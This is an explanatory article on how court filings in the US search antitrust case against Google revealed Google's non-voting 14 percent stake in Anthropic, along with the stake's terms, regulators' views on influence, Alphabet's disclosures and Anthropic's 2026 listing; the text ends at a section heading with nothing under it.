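# The court filings that revealed Google's 14 percent stake in Anthropic

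## Why was Anthropic filing papers in a case about Google Search?

Anthropic, founded in 2021, makes the Claude chatbot and the AI models behind it. Google, one of its investors, had put in more than $3 billion by March 2025. Anthropic also buys cloud computing and specialized AI chips from Google. In October 2025, Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic, Google in Talks on Multibillion-Dollar Cloud Deal* reported talks on a further deal worth tens of billions of dollars. Google's own Gemini models also compete with Claude.

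Google kept the size of its stake in Anthropic secret for years. *Inside Google's Investment in the A.I. Start-Up Anthropic* (Cade Metz, Nico Grant and David McCabe, New York Times, 11 March 2025) put it at 14 percent, based on papers Anthropic had filed in *United States v. Google*, an antitrust case about internet search. Anthropic was neither a party to the case nor accused of anything in it. It filed the papers because the government had asked the court to make Google sell its holdings in AI companies, and Anthropic wanted a say before the judge decided.

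### The search case and the 2024 ruling

The US Department of Justice and 11 states sued Google on 20 October 2020 in the federal trial court in Washington, D.C. Another 38 states and territories brought a similar suit, *Colorado v. Google*, about two months later. Judge Amit Mehta heard the two cases together.

The suits rested on Section 2 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against monopolies. Section 2 makes it illegal to win or keep a monopoly by shutting competitors out, but not simply to have one. The plaintiffs therefore had to prove that Google held monopoly power in a defined market and that it had used exclusionary conduct there that harmed competition.

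The conduct in question was a set of contracts under which Google paid phone manufacturers, wireless carriers, and browser makers such as Apple and Mozilla to make Google the default search engine on new devices and browsers. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) summarizes Mehta's earlier findings about these deals. He found that they closed off a substantial part of the market, kept rivals from collecting enough queries to improve their search results, and gave other companies less reason to invest in search. He also found that Google could raise the price of text ads without any real check from competitors.

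On 5 August 2024, after a trial the previous autumn, Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in two US markets, general search services and general search text advertising (the text ads that run with search results). But he found no monopoly power in the broader market for search advertising, and he rejected the states' complaint about SA360, a Google tool for managing ad campaigns. None of the contracts he ruled against concerned an investment in an AI company.

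The ruling is still under appeal. *WLF Amicus Brief United States v Google CADC* (2026), from the free-market legal group Washington Legal Foundation, lists it first among the rulings under review. The latest government brief on the U.S. Department of Justice's case page, *U.S. and Plaintiff States v. Google LLC [2020]* is dated 29 October 2026.

### The remedies phase, and how AI came into it

At the parties' request, Mehta had divided the case into two phases. He found Google liable in the first, and the second, the remedies phase, was to decide what the company had to do about it. The remedies phase opened on 18 September 2024. Mehta set aside about six months for discovery, in which the two sides obtain documents and testimony from each other and from outsiders, and then a three-week hearing in the spring of 2025.

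Each side also drafted a proposed final judgment, the order it wanted the judge to sign. The plaintiffs filed their first version on 20 November 2024, Google filed one a month later, and both sides revised their drafts on 7 March 2025. A draft binds nobody unless the judge adopts it, but a company that depends on Google for money or computing power has to plan for that possibility.

Google offered modest changes to its distribution contracts. The plaintiffs wanted a divestiture (a court-ordered sale of a business or shareholding) of Google's Chrome browser, and possibly of the Android operating system later. They also wanted Google to stop paying partners for search placement and to share search data with competitors.

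Much of this went beyond the contracts that Mehta had found illegal, but the plaintiffs argued that the law allows it. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Executive Summary of Plaintiffs' Revised Proposed Final Judgment* (2025), they argued that only forbidding a repeat of the illegal conduct would let the monopolist keep what it had gained. They cited Supreme Court decisions under which a remedy may be forward-looking, and may even restrict otherwise lawful conduct, if that keeps the illegal practice from coming back.

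AI entered the case through that forward-looking part. At the liability trial in 2023, no witness had testified that generative AI products posed a near-term threat to search engines. According to the District Court's opinion, the first witness at the remedies hearing made them a central issue. By then, tens of millions of people were asking chatbots for information they would once have looked up on a search engine. Mehta's examples included Claude, ChatGPT and Perplexity. The plaintiffs worried that Google would use its position in AI to get around whatever the court ordered on search. Google could do that by buying stakes in companies that might otherwise challenge it.

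### The investment ban of November 2024

The plaintiffs' initial proposed final judgment dealt with that worry directly. As the Department of Justice later described the clause, it would have prohibited Google from owning or acquiring any investment or interest in:

- a rival in search or in search text ads;
- a search distributor, meaning a company through which people reach a search engine;
- a rival "query-based AI product"; or
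- a rival ads technology.

The proposal would have barred Google from owning such interests as well as acquiring them, so Google would have had to sell the shares it already held. Anthropic told the court that Google would need to "divest any interest in any company that controls an 'AI Product'", as quoted in *Anthropic 'blindsided' by DOJ remedy proposal in Google case, US court told* (MLex, 2025). The plaintiffs' description contains no exception for small stakes or non-voting shares. Anthropic also warned of a "forced, expedited sale", according to *Anthropic Wants To Weigh In On Google Search Monopoly Fight* (MediaPost).

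PYMNTS reported in *Anthropic Tries to Halt Government's Plans for Google* that the proposal would also have barred Google from "working with" companies that handle search information for consumers, a category that included AI products. Such a ban would be serious for Anthropic, which buys its computing power from Google. In its filings, Anthropic referred both to a remedy that would end the relationship and to one that would force a sale of stock.

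Whether the clause covered Anthropic depended on whether Claude counted as a rival query-based AI product. Metz, Grant and McCabe wrote only that the proposal "could have included" Google's stake, since people could turn to Claude with search queries, but Anthropic treated the threat as real.

### Anthropic asks to take part

An outsider can take part in a lawsuit in two main ways. It can intervene, which means joining the case with some or all of the rights of a party, such as presenting witnesses and cross-examining the other side's. Or it can file a written argument, called a brief, as an *amicus curiae* (friend of the court) without becoming a party. Such a brief ordinarily relies on evidence the parties have already submitted.

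Apple, which stood to lose its multibillion-dollar search deal with Google, moved to intervene on 23 December 2024. Mehta refused. According to Courthouse News, he thought that Apple's participation would add several days of discovery and testimony to a crowded schedule, and that Google's other distribution partners, such as Samsung and AT&T, would then ask for the same. He offered to let Apple submit sworn written statements and file a written argument after the hearing instead, but Apple appealed.

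On 14 February 2025, nearly three months after the plaintiffs published their draft, Anthropic asked for the same terms as Apple and said it would seek to intervene if Apple's appeal succeeded. Anthropic argued in its motion that the investment ban had "blindsided" it and would help its larger competitors. It supported the motion with a memorandum and a sworn declaration from Tom Brown, one of its co-founders. Google took no position on the request. A trade report, MediaPost's *DOJ Opposes Anthropic Request To Enter Google Antitrust Battle*, wrongly gives Brown's title as chief executive, a post held by Dario Amodei.

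The plaintiffs opposed Anthropic's request on 28 February. According to *DOJ asks US judge to block Anthropic intervention in Google search monopoly* (MLex, 2025), they objected to the sworn evidence, not to a friend-of-the-court brief, arguing that an outsider who puts evidence into the record is in effect intervening, whatever it calls its request. They said that the request came too late for intervention and that Google could adequately represent Anthropic's interests.

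This dispute over labels probably helps explain why the ownership figures were in the court's files. A company that only wants to argue about the law can speak in general terms. Anthropic wanted to prove that a sale would hurt it, and describing what Google held and on what terms helped it do that.

In their revised draft of 7 March, the plaintiffs dropped the forced sale of AI holdings and asked instead that Google be required to tell the government about a planned investment before completing it. Anthropic continued with its motion, filing a reply to the plaintiffs' opposition that same day. Mehta told its lawyers to attend a hearing on 10 March to discuss the motion.

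### How the sealed figures became readable

Anthropic had filed its papers in two versions. In the public version, it blacked out the confidential passages of the memorandum and of Brown's declaration. It filed the complete version under seal, so that only authorized people could read it, along with a motion asking Mehta to keep it sealed and a further declaration by Brown supporting that request. All of these filings appear under 14 February in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's docket, *United States of America et al v. Google LLC* (2025).

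The redacted public version of the filing omitted Google's percentage stake but still revealed some details of the investment. An MLex report published within hours of the filing described Google as a minority investor with non-voting shares and no board seat. Press reports at the time put Google's total investment at around $3 billion.

Anthropic's law firm then sent an unredacted copy to the New York Times. Metz, Grant and McCabe disclosed this in their article and added that the newspaper had argued for greater public access to the case, but they did not explain why the firm sent it. The technology writer M.G. Siegler expressed surprise in *The Curious Case of Amazon's Anthropic Stake*. The timing is strange because Anthropic's request to keep these papers sealed was still pending. Google declined to comment on the financial terms of its stake, and Anthropic declined to comment.

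The public learned what Google owned from the article on 11 March. Four days earlier, the plaintiffs had dropped the forced-sale proposal that prompted Anthropic to disclose the stake in its filings.

Ten days later the New York Times Company filed a motion to unseal a document and gain access to the case's records and proceedings. It had some reason to do so, since part of the 10 March hearing was sealed as well as filings. On 24 March Mehta allowed the court reporter to release that part of the transcript only to the Justice Department and Anthropic.

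In a single order on 3 April, Mehta denied Anthropic permission to take part but granted its motion to file under seal. By then, the figures had been in print for more than three weeks. A week later, he called in the newspaper's lawyers to argue their motion. The same day, he issued an order on how the parties should present and release evidence at the coming hearing.

The District Court's docket lists no public, unredacted version of Anthropic's papers through the end of April 2025. The public knows the sealed figures (Google's 14 percent stake, a 15 percent cap and a $750 million loan convertible into shares) through the article by Metz, Grant and McCabe. Readers can't check these figures against the public memorandum and declaration, because both are redacted.

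## What did the filings show about Google's stake, and how much influence did it give?

The filings showed that Google owned 14 percent of Anthropic and could own no more than 15 percent. Its shares carried no votes, and it had no seat on Anthropic's board and no right to send a board observer, who may attend meetings but not vote. Google was to lend Anthropic a further $750 million in September 2025 through a convertible note, which the two companies had agreed on in 2023. It had already invested more than $3 billion, according to the New York Times.

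Google's shares gave it a claim on Anthropic's value but no voting rights, which normally let shareholders choose directors and approve or block a merger. A company can also gain influence by supplying something hard to replace, and Google supplied Anthropic with computing power as well as money.

### How Google built up its 14 percent

The investment became public in February 2023, when Google announced a cloud partnership with Anthropic. In *Google is investing $300M in an OpenAI challenger*, Mollman (2023) cited press reports that Google would pay $300 million for roughly 10 percent of Anthropic, and that the deal could value the company at about $5 billion. These figures aren't quite consistent, since $300 million is only 6 percent of $5 billion.

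In October 2022, Google and Anthropic signed the first version of a side letter, a separate agreement that gave Google certain rights. *Alphabet Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024), a decision by the UK's merger regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), disclosed the letter.

By October 2023 Google had invested $550 million in Anthropic, and it then agreed to invest up to $2 billion more. Sharecast's *UK competition regulator drops probe into Google's Anthropic investment* says Google would invest $500 million of that upfront and the rest over time. The $750 million note may have been one of the later installments, but the Times didn't say so.

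These publicly reported sums add up to $2.55 billion, the same total given in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff report from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US antitrust agency. The Times's figure of more than $3 billion therefore includes at least $450 million that the FTC's total did not.

If the early reports were right, Google put in about ten times its first $300 million, but its stake rose only from roughly 10 percent to 14. This was mainly because Anthropic's shares had become far more expensive as its valuation rose from about $5 billion to $61.5 billion in two years. Anthropic also kept selling new shares to others, which shrinks the percentage held by anyone who doesn't buy. Data Center Dynamics pointed out that Amazon, which was investing around $8 billion, might not own more than Google because it had invested later.

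### How a loan turns into shares

A convertible note generally works like this:

1. The investor lends the company money. For that sum it is a lender and not yet a shareholder.
2. An event named in the contract, such as a new funding round or a stock market listing, allows or forces the loan to convert.
3. The company divides the amount owed, including any interest, by a conversion price. Contracts often use the share price in the next funding round, sometimes with a discount for the early lender.
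4. The company issues that number of new shares and cancels the debt. The other shareholders keep their shares but now own a smaller percentage.

According to the CMA, any conversion would give Google only non-voting shares. The $750 million could therefore increase Google's claim on Anthropic's value without giving it a vote.

If converting the whole loan into shares would push the investor over an ownership ceiling, only part of it can convert. The rest stays a loan until the investor's percentage falls, for example because the company sells shares to someone else, or until the parties change the ceiling.

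In March 2025 Anthropic closed a funding round that valued it at $61.5 billion, so 14 percent of the company was worth about $8.6 billion. If the whole $750 million loan converted at that valuation, without interest or a discount, Google would hold about $9.36 billion of a company worth $62.25 billion. That is about 15.04 percent, slightly over the 15 percent ceiling, so only about $724 million could convert and the remaining $26 million or so would have to stay a loan.

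Google's stake after conversion depends heavily on the conversion price. Full conversion at half the March valuation would raise the stake to about 16.0 percent, well above the ceiling, while conversion at twice that valuation would raise it to only 14.5 percent.

The Times gave no conversion price. Anthropic still treats such prices as confidential and blacked out several in the contracts it published for its 2026 listing, as Rijo reported in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (2026).

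The Times did not say whether the 14 percent included shares from notes that had not yet converted. If it included the shares from the $750 million note, converting that note would not raise the figure. The CMA measured Google's holding as a share of "fully diluted equity", which generally includes shares the company may have to issue later, but it blacked out the percentage.

Anthropic filed its main papers on 14 February, before it closed its $3.5 billion funding round in March, so the 14 percent figure may predate that round. If it does, and Google bought none of the new shares, Google's stake would have fallen to about 13.2 percent. The whole note could then have converted at the March valuation without reaching the ceiling.

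Amazon's notes can convert only while Amazon's stake is at or below 12 percent, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO*. At the listing in November 2026, Amazon held 14.6 percent and chose not to waive this cap. Full conversion would have raised its stake to 23.6 percent. Since Amazon could waive its own cap, a cap like this doesn't necessarily exist to protect the borrower. The Times did not report who, if anyone, could waive Google's cap.

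### What was the stake worth?

The Times reported that Google's investment was worth a "significant amount more" than Anthropic's latest funding round. That must mean the $3.5 billion Anthropic raised in the round, not the $61.5 billion valuation in the article's next sentence, because a 14 percent stake can't be worth more than the whole company. At the March valuation, Google's stake was worth about two and a half times the amount raised.

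### The UK regulator's answer on influence

Anthropic said in its filings that it had worked to avoid being owned or dominated by a single tech giant. The CMA had looked into Google's influence a few months before and reached its decision on 19 November 2024.

The CMA can review a deal under UK merger law only if two businesses have come under common ownership or control. The lowest level of control that counts is "material influence", meaning the ability to affect a company's strategic direction and commercial goals. An investor can have it without voting rights, so the regulator also had to consider Google's role as a supplier and a source of funding.

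The CMA first considered Google's rights as a shareholder. Google had no votes and no right to choose a director. The CMA also asked about the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic and elect some of its directors. Anthropic answered that, as far as it knew, no trustee worked or had worked at Google.

But the Times's account doesn't mention that Google had the right, under the side letter, to consult with and advise Anthropic's management on significant business issues. The published decision blacks out some of those issues, along with other rights in the letter. The CMA learned about these rights only in April 2024, while examining Amazon's investment in Anthropic.

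The CMA accepted that consultation rights could in principle give an investor influence, but thought this unlikely here because other investors had the same or similar rights and their interests might differ from Google's. It made a similar point about Google's expertise, noting that Amazon and other shareholders had plenty of their own. It also found no evidence that Anthropic was deferring to Google when it set its commercial policy.

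The CMA concluded that Anthropic had arranged its supply contracts to avoid depending on one company. Amazon was its primary cloud provider in 2023, customers could get Claude through several channels, and Anthropic kept raising money from a range of investors. Internal documents from Google and Anthropic showed a lot of contact between the two companies, but most of it was technical. None of the agreements gave Google material influence, for instance by requiring Anthropic to get Google's consent before taking certain steps.

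The CMA therefore decided it had no power to review the partnership. The East Anglian Daily Times reported that Anthropic welcomed the outcome and called itself "an independent company".

The CMA's finding that Google had no material influence over Anthropic is the best evidence that Google did not control the company, because the regulator read contracts and internal documents that outsiders can't see. But because of that finding, the CMA never assessed whether the partnership weakened competition. Its figures on Anthropic's computing suppliers were also from 2023.

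### What would it cost Anthropic to leave?

In a declaration for Anthropic, co-founder Tom Brown said that the company would "suffer grievous harm" if a court forced Google to end their relationship. Anthropic had a reason to stress the harm, since it was arguing against the government's proposal. Still, Brown's statement is compatible with the CMA's finding, because a company can have several suppliers and be badly hurt by losing one.

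The FTC's staff had looked at this kind of dependence. In January 2024 the agency ordered five companies to hand over information about Google's and Amazon's partnerships with Anthropic and Microsoft's with OpenAI. The staff published their report a year later, about two months before the Times revealed Google's stake.

The report found that the AI developers had to spend a large part of the money they received on cloud services from the same investors, which it calls "circular spending". Based on public reports, it put Anthropic's commitment to Google at $3 billion or more, which exceeds the $2.55 billion it listed as Google's investment. The arrangement also limits the investor's risk. One unnamed cloud company wrote internally that if its partner ran out of money, it could resell the computing capacity or use it itself.

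Leaving a cloud provider can be slow and expensive. Google designs its own AI chips and offers them only through its cloud, so a developer that relies on them has to switch chips if it leaves, and rewrite the software that deals directly with the chips. Even changing only the cloud provider can take a long time. OpenAI agreed to move to Microsoft's cloud in July 2019 and, judging by its public code, was still moving 17 months later.

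The staff also worried that cloud companies could use what they learn from their partners to build competing products. Depending on the deal, a cloud company may see an AI developer's finances, its customers' usage or its plans for new chips. Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair, said in its press release that such partnerships can "create lock-in" and reveal sensitive information.

It is hard to tell how much of this applies to Google and Anthropic. The report combines or anonymizes much of its evidence, and some of its strongest examples concern Microsoft, which was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider. According to the CMA, Google's agreements to supply Anthropic with computing power and to sell its models were both non-exclusive. The FTC's staff also warned that they had not done a full legal or economic analysis. They described ways a cloud company could gain influence but did not show that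 Google had used any of them.

### The commitments of 2026

Anthropic's commitment to Google has grown about fortyfold since then. In the 2026 prospectus for its stock market listing, Anthropic said it must pay Google a minimum of about $121.3 billion from April 2026 to July 2033, Lichtenberg reported. That averages about $16.5 billion a year, and Anthropic owes the money "regardless of actual usage".

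Besides its business with Google, Anthropic has committed at least $110 billion to Amazon through April 2036, and its filing showed $417 billion in future computing and infrastructure leases overall, according to Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026), in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*. This supports the CMA's point that Anthropic spreads its purchases. But a second supplier helps less when the payments to the first are fixed, because Anthropic could move its work to Amazon's chips and still owe Google for the capacity it had agreed to buy.

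Google also depends on Anthropic, since it would not want to lose a customer of this size. Bloomberg's *Google Plans to Invest Up to $40 Billion in Anthropic* (2026) reported that in April 2026 Google promised $10 billion, and another $30 billion if Anthropic meets performance targets.

In the prospectus, Anthropic acknowledged conflicts of interest that it called "difficult to fully anticipate or mitigate". Google, Amazon and Microsoft are at once its investors, customers, distributors and competitors. Anthropic warned that they might put their own computing needs, or those of rival AI companies they have invested in, ahead of Anthropic's. It also warned that they might learn things about its operations that help them compete with it.

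Anthropic has also come to depend more on the three companies for sales. Their cloud marketplaces accounted for about 44 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, up from 11 percent in 2023. The cloud companies keep a fee on these sales and can see some of Anthropic's prices and commercial terms.

These passages show that Anthropic considered the conflicts serious enough to disclose, even though Google still had no vote. They are not evidence that Google has mistreated Anthropic, because a company has to warn investors in its prospectus about things that could go wrong.

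Khan took a similar view, telling the news site Axios in November 2026, the week of the listing, that the stakes create "the deep kind of conflicts" that regulators had worried about. She had opened the inquiry into these partnerships as FTC chair, so she was not a neutral observer, but Anthropic's own disclosures support her on this point. It is less clear whether the conflicts have given Google any say over Anthropic's decisions. The CMA found no sign of that in 2024, when Anthropic owed Google far less.

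## What had securities filings left out, and when did the figures appear there?

Before March 2025, Alphabet, Google's parent company, did not state in its accounts what percentage of Anthropic Google owned. Alphabet combined the investment with its other holdings in private companies and published only totals. Google's percentage appeared in a securities filing in the autumn of 2026, when Anthropic was preparing to list its shares.

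### What Alphabet's accounts showed

Public companies in the US file an annual report (Form 10-K) and shorter quarterly reports (Form 10-Q) with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Alphabet filed its 10-K for 2024 in early February 2025, about five weeks before the New York Times revealed the 14 percent stake.

Alphabet's balance sheet listed $38.0 billion of "non-marketable securities", which were mostly shares in companies without a stock market listing. The notes on these investments broke the total down by accounting method and by gains and losses, but not by company. They didn't name Anthropic or give Google's percentage stake in it or any cap on that stake.

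Alphabet reported its convertible notes separately, under "other non-current assets". The notes had grown from $921 million at the end of 2023 to $2.9 billion a year later, but Alphabet did not say who owed it the money. It also reported $1.5 billion of future funding commitments to a group of private companies and energy projects. The $750 million that Google had agreed to lend Anthropic in September 2025 may have been part of that sum.

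In one passage, Alphabet told investors that it held debt and shares in companies with which it had also made commercial deals at about the same time. Alphabet gave no examples, but the description fits Anthropic well, since Anthropic had taken Google's money and bought its cloud services.

Alphabet did name Character.ai, a chatbot company. In August 2024 it paid Character.ai $2.7 billion for a license to its technology and hired some of its staff. That was less than Google had invested in Anthropic, but Alphabet had to account for the deal as the purchase of a business, which requires more detailed disclosure.

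In its report for the first quarter of 2025, Alphabet (2025) disclosed that it had converted $3.0 billion of convertible notes into shares, leaving it with $423 million of notes. It again did not name the issuers. Anthropic may well have issued most of the converted notes, since it closed a large funding round that March and such rounds often trigger conversion.

If Anthropic issued all $3.0 billion of the shares, the 14 percent in the court papers must already have included them. Adding them on top of that 14 percent, at the March valuation, would have raised Google's stake to about 18 percent, above the 15 percent cap.

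Amazon was more open, discussing Anthropic by name in its reports, but it did not give its ownership percentage either. As late as June 2026, Fortune (2026) could only cite estimates in the "mid-to-high teens", based on Amazon's public filings.

### Why Alphabet could lawfully say nothing

US securities law requires a company to disclose only what specific rules call for, plus whatever keeps its statements from being misleading. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the Supreme Court said that silence is not misleading unless there is a duty to disclose. In *Macquarie v. Moab Partners* (2024), it held that investors can't sue over a pure omission under the SEC rule against misleading statements. Leaving out the Anthropic stake was therefore unlawful only if a rule required the company to report it or if the omission made Alphabet's other statements misleading.

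Both questions depend partly on materiality. Under *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), a fact is material if a reasonable shareholder would very likely consider it important. There is no fixed threshold. Under 1999 SEC staff guidance on accounting errors, 5 percent can serve as a starting point, but smaller amounts can matter in context. At the March 2025 valuation, Google's stake was worth about $8.6 billion, or 1.9 percent of Alphabet's $450.3 billion in assets. No customer, including Anthropic, provided more than 10 percent of Alphabet's revenue in 2022, 2023 or 2024.

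The accounting rules for minority stakes probably mattered most. They depend on whether the investor has "significant influence" over the other company. An investor with at least 20 percent of the voting stock is presumed to have it, and one with less is presumed not to, though other evidence can overturn either presumption.

An investor with significant influence generally uses the equity method, which means that it records its share of the other company's profits and losses. If the holding is material, it must also disclose the company's name and the percentage it owns. Alphabet accounts for most of its other private holdings in a simpler way, called the measurement alternative:

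1. It records the shares at what it paid for them.
2. It raises or lowers that value when someone buys the same or similar shares from the same company at a different price, for example in a new funding round.
3. It writes the shares down if they have lost value for other reasons.
4. It reports the changes as gains or losses in its profit, even though it has sold nothing.

The rules require combined totals for these holdings, not a list of companies. Alphabet didn't say which accounting method it used for Anthropic, but it almost certainly wasn't the equity method. Later press accounts attribute large gains to the rising price of Anthropic's shares, and the equity method doesn't record such gains.

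Alphabet's decision not to use the equity method looks defensible, though there is a reasonable argument against it. Google had no votes or board seat, and the UK's merger regulator had found that it lacked even "material influence", a different legal test that concerns many of the same facts. But the accounting rules also list large transactions between the two companies and dependence on the investor's technology as signs of significant influence, and Anthropic bought both cloud services and specialized chips from Google.

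An investor that acquires more than 5 percent of a company's shares usually has to file a public report with the SEC if the shares carry votes and belong to a class registered with the agency. Google's shares in Anthropic met neither condition, so the requirement didn't apply.

Anthropic had to disclose little while it was private. A private company that raises money from professional investors typically files a short notice, Form D, which gives the amount raised and names the directors and executives. The company doesn't have to list its shareholders.

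### When the gains became half of Alphabet's profit

The argument from size weakened as Anthropic's value rose. In the first quarter of 2025, Alphabet reported a net unrealized gain of $9.3 billion on its private holdings. Anthropic can't have produced all of it, because the gain was larger than the value of Google's whole stake at the time. Alphabet also owned shares in the rocket company SpaceX, which was still private. Because Alphabet reported only the total, shareholders could not tell how much came from each company.

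A year later the gain was $36.3 billion, according to Alphabet's first-quarter report (2026). In April 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that revaluing private holdings, primarily Anthropic, had supplied about $28.7 billion of Alphabet's record $62.6 billion profit for the quarter. The earnings release disclosed this contribution only in a footnote. The $28.7 billion is probably the gain after tax.

Amazon stated its own gain more directly, reporting in its earnings release that profit included $16.8 billion before tax "from our investments in Anthropic". Amazon told Fortune that the increase in value was triggered by a new Anthropic funding round and the conversion of some of its notes into preferred stock.

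By this point it was much harder to call the details of Google's stake immaterial. A shareholder who knows the percentage can estimate how a new funding round will affect Alphabet's profit. At 14 percent, every $100 billion added to the value of Anthropic's existing shares would bring Alphabet a gain of about $14 billion before tax. Without the percentage, shareholders can't tell how much of Alphabet's profit depends on Anthropic's share price.

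Anthropic had also become a large Google customer, with a minimum commitment of about $121.3 billion. That equals almost a quarter of the $513.9 billion in future Google Cloud revenue that Alphabet had under contract at the end of June 2026, although Alphabet may not count the whole commitment in that total.

This is a good argument that Alphabet should have said more by 2026. It doesn't show that Alphabet broke a rule, and it applies much less to the 2024 annual report, when the stake was a small part of a very large company. Alphabet's lawyers and accountants will have assessed what was material, but outsiders can't check their assessment.

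In its report for the second quarter of 2026, Alphabet (2026) named SpaceX, whose shares by then had a quoted market price. It disclosed $94.1 billion of SpaceX stock and the restrictions on selling it. Alphabet still reported its private holdings as a total, which had reached $124.3 billion.

### The April 2026 investment

Alphabet's first-quarter report also includes Google's April promise of $10 billion up front and up to $30 billion later, but Alphabet described the recipient only as "a future private investment".

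According to the report, Google would pay the $30 billion in installments if Anthropic met operational and financial targets through 2030, and the money could take the form of loans or shares. Alphabet accounted for this promise as a derivative, a contract whose value depends on something else, and said that its fair value was not material. Alphabet's funding commitments to private companies and similar entities rose from $1.1 billion to $40.7 billion in three months.

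Alphabet included both amounts in its figures for 31 March, so the two companies had apparently settled the main terms several weeks before the public heard about them in late April.

Anyone who had read the news could match these figures to Anthropic, but they didn't show how much of the company Google owned. In June 2026, Fortune (2026) relied on the court documents for both the 14 percent stake and the 15 percent cap. Those documents were more than a year old, and Anthropic's valuation had since risen from $61.5 billion to $965 billion. Fortune applied the old 14 percent figure to the new valuation and put Google's stake at roughly $135 billion.

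### Anthropic's own filings

Anthropic started the process of going public on 1 June 2026. Anthropic (2026) announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement, the document a company must file before selling shares to the public. The SEC reviews such drafts in private, and the announcement included nothing about who owned the company.

The public version followed on 26 October. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) described the holders of its non-voting Class N stock as "primarily strategic business partners". Class N shares have the same economic rights as the Class A shares sold to the public. Google can't vote its Class N shares, but if it sells them to an unrelated buyer, they generally turn into Class A shares, which carry one vote each.

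Anthropic also published 33 exhibits, including contracts with its investors. Rijo reported that the contracts let Google tie the $30 billion to revenue targets, a more specific condition than Alphabet's "operational and financial milestones".

Anthropic blacked out some terms under SEC rules that let a company hide parts of a contract if they are not material and the company treats them as confidential. Companies don't need permission first, though SEC staff can ask to see the full text. In the search case, Anthropic had to ask Judge Mehta to keep its papers sealed.

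The ownership figures changed slightly before the listing. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) is dated 17 November. The next day, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026) took the percentages in its title from the preliminary filing. According to Lichtenberg, the final prospectus put Google's stake at 13.4 percent after the 19 November listing.

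Google's 13.4 percent stake consisted of 1.77 billion Class N shares, worth about $147 billion at the offering price of $83. The stake included about $10 billion of stock that Google bought at that price in a private sale alongside the listing. Without that purchase, Google would have had about 1.65 billion shares.

The percentages in the court papers and at the listing may not measure the same thing, so they are not enough to conclude that Google's stake barely changed. If 1.77 billion shares are 13.4 percent of Anthropic, all its shares were worth about $1.1 trillion at $83 each. Fortune put Anthropic's valuation at $1.5 trillion, which presumably counts shares that Anthropic may have to issue later, for example to employees and holders of convertible notes. On that basis, Google owned about 9.8 percent.

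This probably also explains why Fortune's June estimate of $135 billion was too high. At the end of that month, Alphabet carried all of its remaining private holdings under the measurement alternative at a total of $124.3 billion.

| | Court papers, as reported in March 2025 | Alphabet's notes on its investments, 2024 to early 2026 | Anthropic's final prospectus, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
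| Is Anthropic named? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Google's percentage | 14 percent | Not given | 13.4 percent after the listing |
| Cap on Google's stake | 15 percent | Not given | Unclear |
| Google's voting rights | None | Not given | Generally none (Class N stock) |
| Google's convertible notes | $750 million due in September 2025 | A total for all companies, when given | Unclear |
| Size of the holding | More than $3 billion invested | A total for all private companies | 1.77 billion shares, worth about $147 billion at $83 |

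The listing did not require Google to file a large-shareholder report on its Class N stock, because those reports don't cover non-voting shares. Future updates on the size of Google's stake may therefore depend on what Anthropic and Alphabet choose to publish or must publish under other rules.

### What happened to the cap and the September 2025 loan?

It is unclear whether the 15 percent cap on Google's stake still applies. Fortune described it as a hard contractual limit in June 2026, but took it from the court papers. Lichtenberg and Rijo reported a cap from Anthropic's 2026 filings, but that one applies to Amazon. Google's 13.4 percent stake doesn't settle the question, because the old limit would have allowed it.

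The answer could affect whether Google can take the full $30 billion in stock. If Google still had all of it to pay and received only shares at $83, its stake would rise to about 15.7 percent of the shares outstanding at the listing. A 15 percent cap would prevent that unless Anthropic issued enough shares to others in the meantime. At a higher share price, Google would receive fewer shares, which would leave more room under the cap.

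The $750 million loan is also hard to trace. Lichtenberg reported that Google had invested about $23 billion in Anthropic before the listing. Earlier reports account for roughly $14 billion of that: a little over $3 billion by March 2025, the $750 million, and the $10 billion agreed in April 2026. Google must have invested around $9 billion more, perhaps in other funding rounds or as early installments of the $30 billion.

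The total is easily large enough to include the September 2025 loan, but it doesn't show whether Google made the loan on schedule or when the loan converted into shares. Alphabet's accounts don't show this either, because they pool its private holdings. The cost of those holdings rose by about $18.2 billion in the second quarter of 2026 alone, so a single $750 million note wouldn't stand out.

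## Did the stake affect what the court ordered Google to do?

The court did not order Google to sell its stake in Anthropic. If the stake made a difference, it did so earlier, in March 2025, when the plaintiffs dropped their demand for a forced sale and asked only that Google be required to notify the government before completing new investments. Judge Mehta refused that request.

### Anthropic's case against a forced sale

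Anthropic argued that Google's AI investments "were never part of this case", according to MediaPost. That was true of the liability ruling.

Anthropic also said the ban would have "serious consequences" for its ability to compete and would give larger competitors an "unjustified windfall". MediaPost reported that Anthropic named OpenAI, Meta and Google's Gemini among those competitors. If Anthropic was right, an order meant to restrain Google would have weakened one of Gemini's rivals.

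A forced sale could have hurt Anthropic mainly by lowering its share price. A seller with a court deadline can't easily wait for a good offer, and 14 percent is a lot of stock to sell in a private company. If Google had sold at a low price, other investors could have used that price as a benchmark, and Anthropic would have had to issue more shares for each dollar it raised.

It's hard to say how large this effect would have been. Anthropic closed its March 2025 funding round while the proposal was still pending, so the threat of a sale didn't deter investors, though an actual order might have.

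The plaintiffs' reply of 28 February was mostly about procedure. *DOJ Opposes Anthropic's Amicus Bid In Google Search Case* (Foretek, 2025) reported that the plaintiffs saw Anthropic's amicus request as an indirect way to intervene in the case.

The plaintiffs said they would need to question Tom Brown under oath and get more documents from Anthropic to test the claims in his declaration. They said there wasn't time for either before the hearing, which was due to start on 21 April. They also argued that Anthropic had known since October 2024, when the plaintiffs first outlined possible remedies, that the case could separate it from Google.

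The plaintiffs reasonably objected that Brown's testimony was late and untested, but this didn't answer Anthropic's main point about how a forced sale would affect competition in AI.

### Why did the plaintiffs drop the ban?

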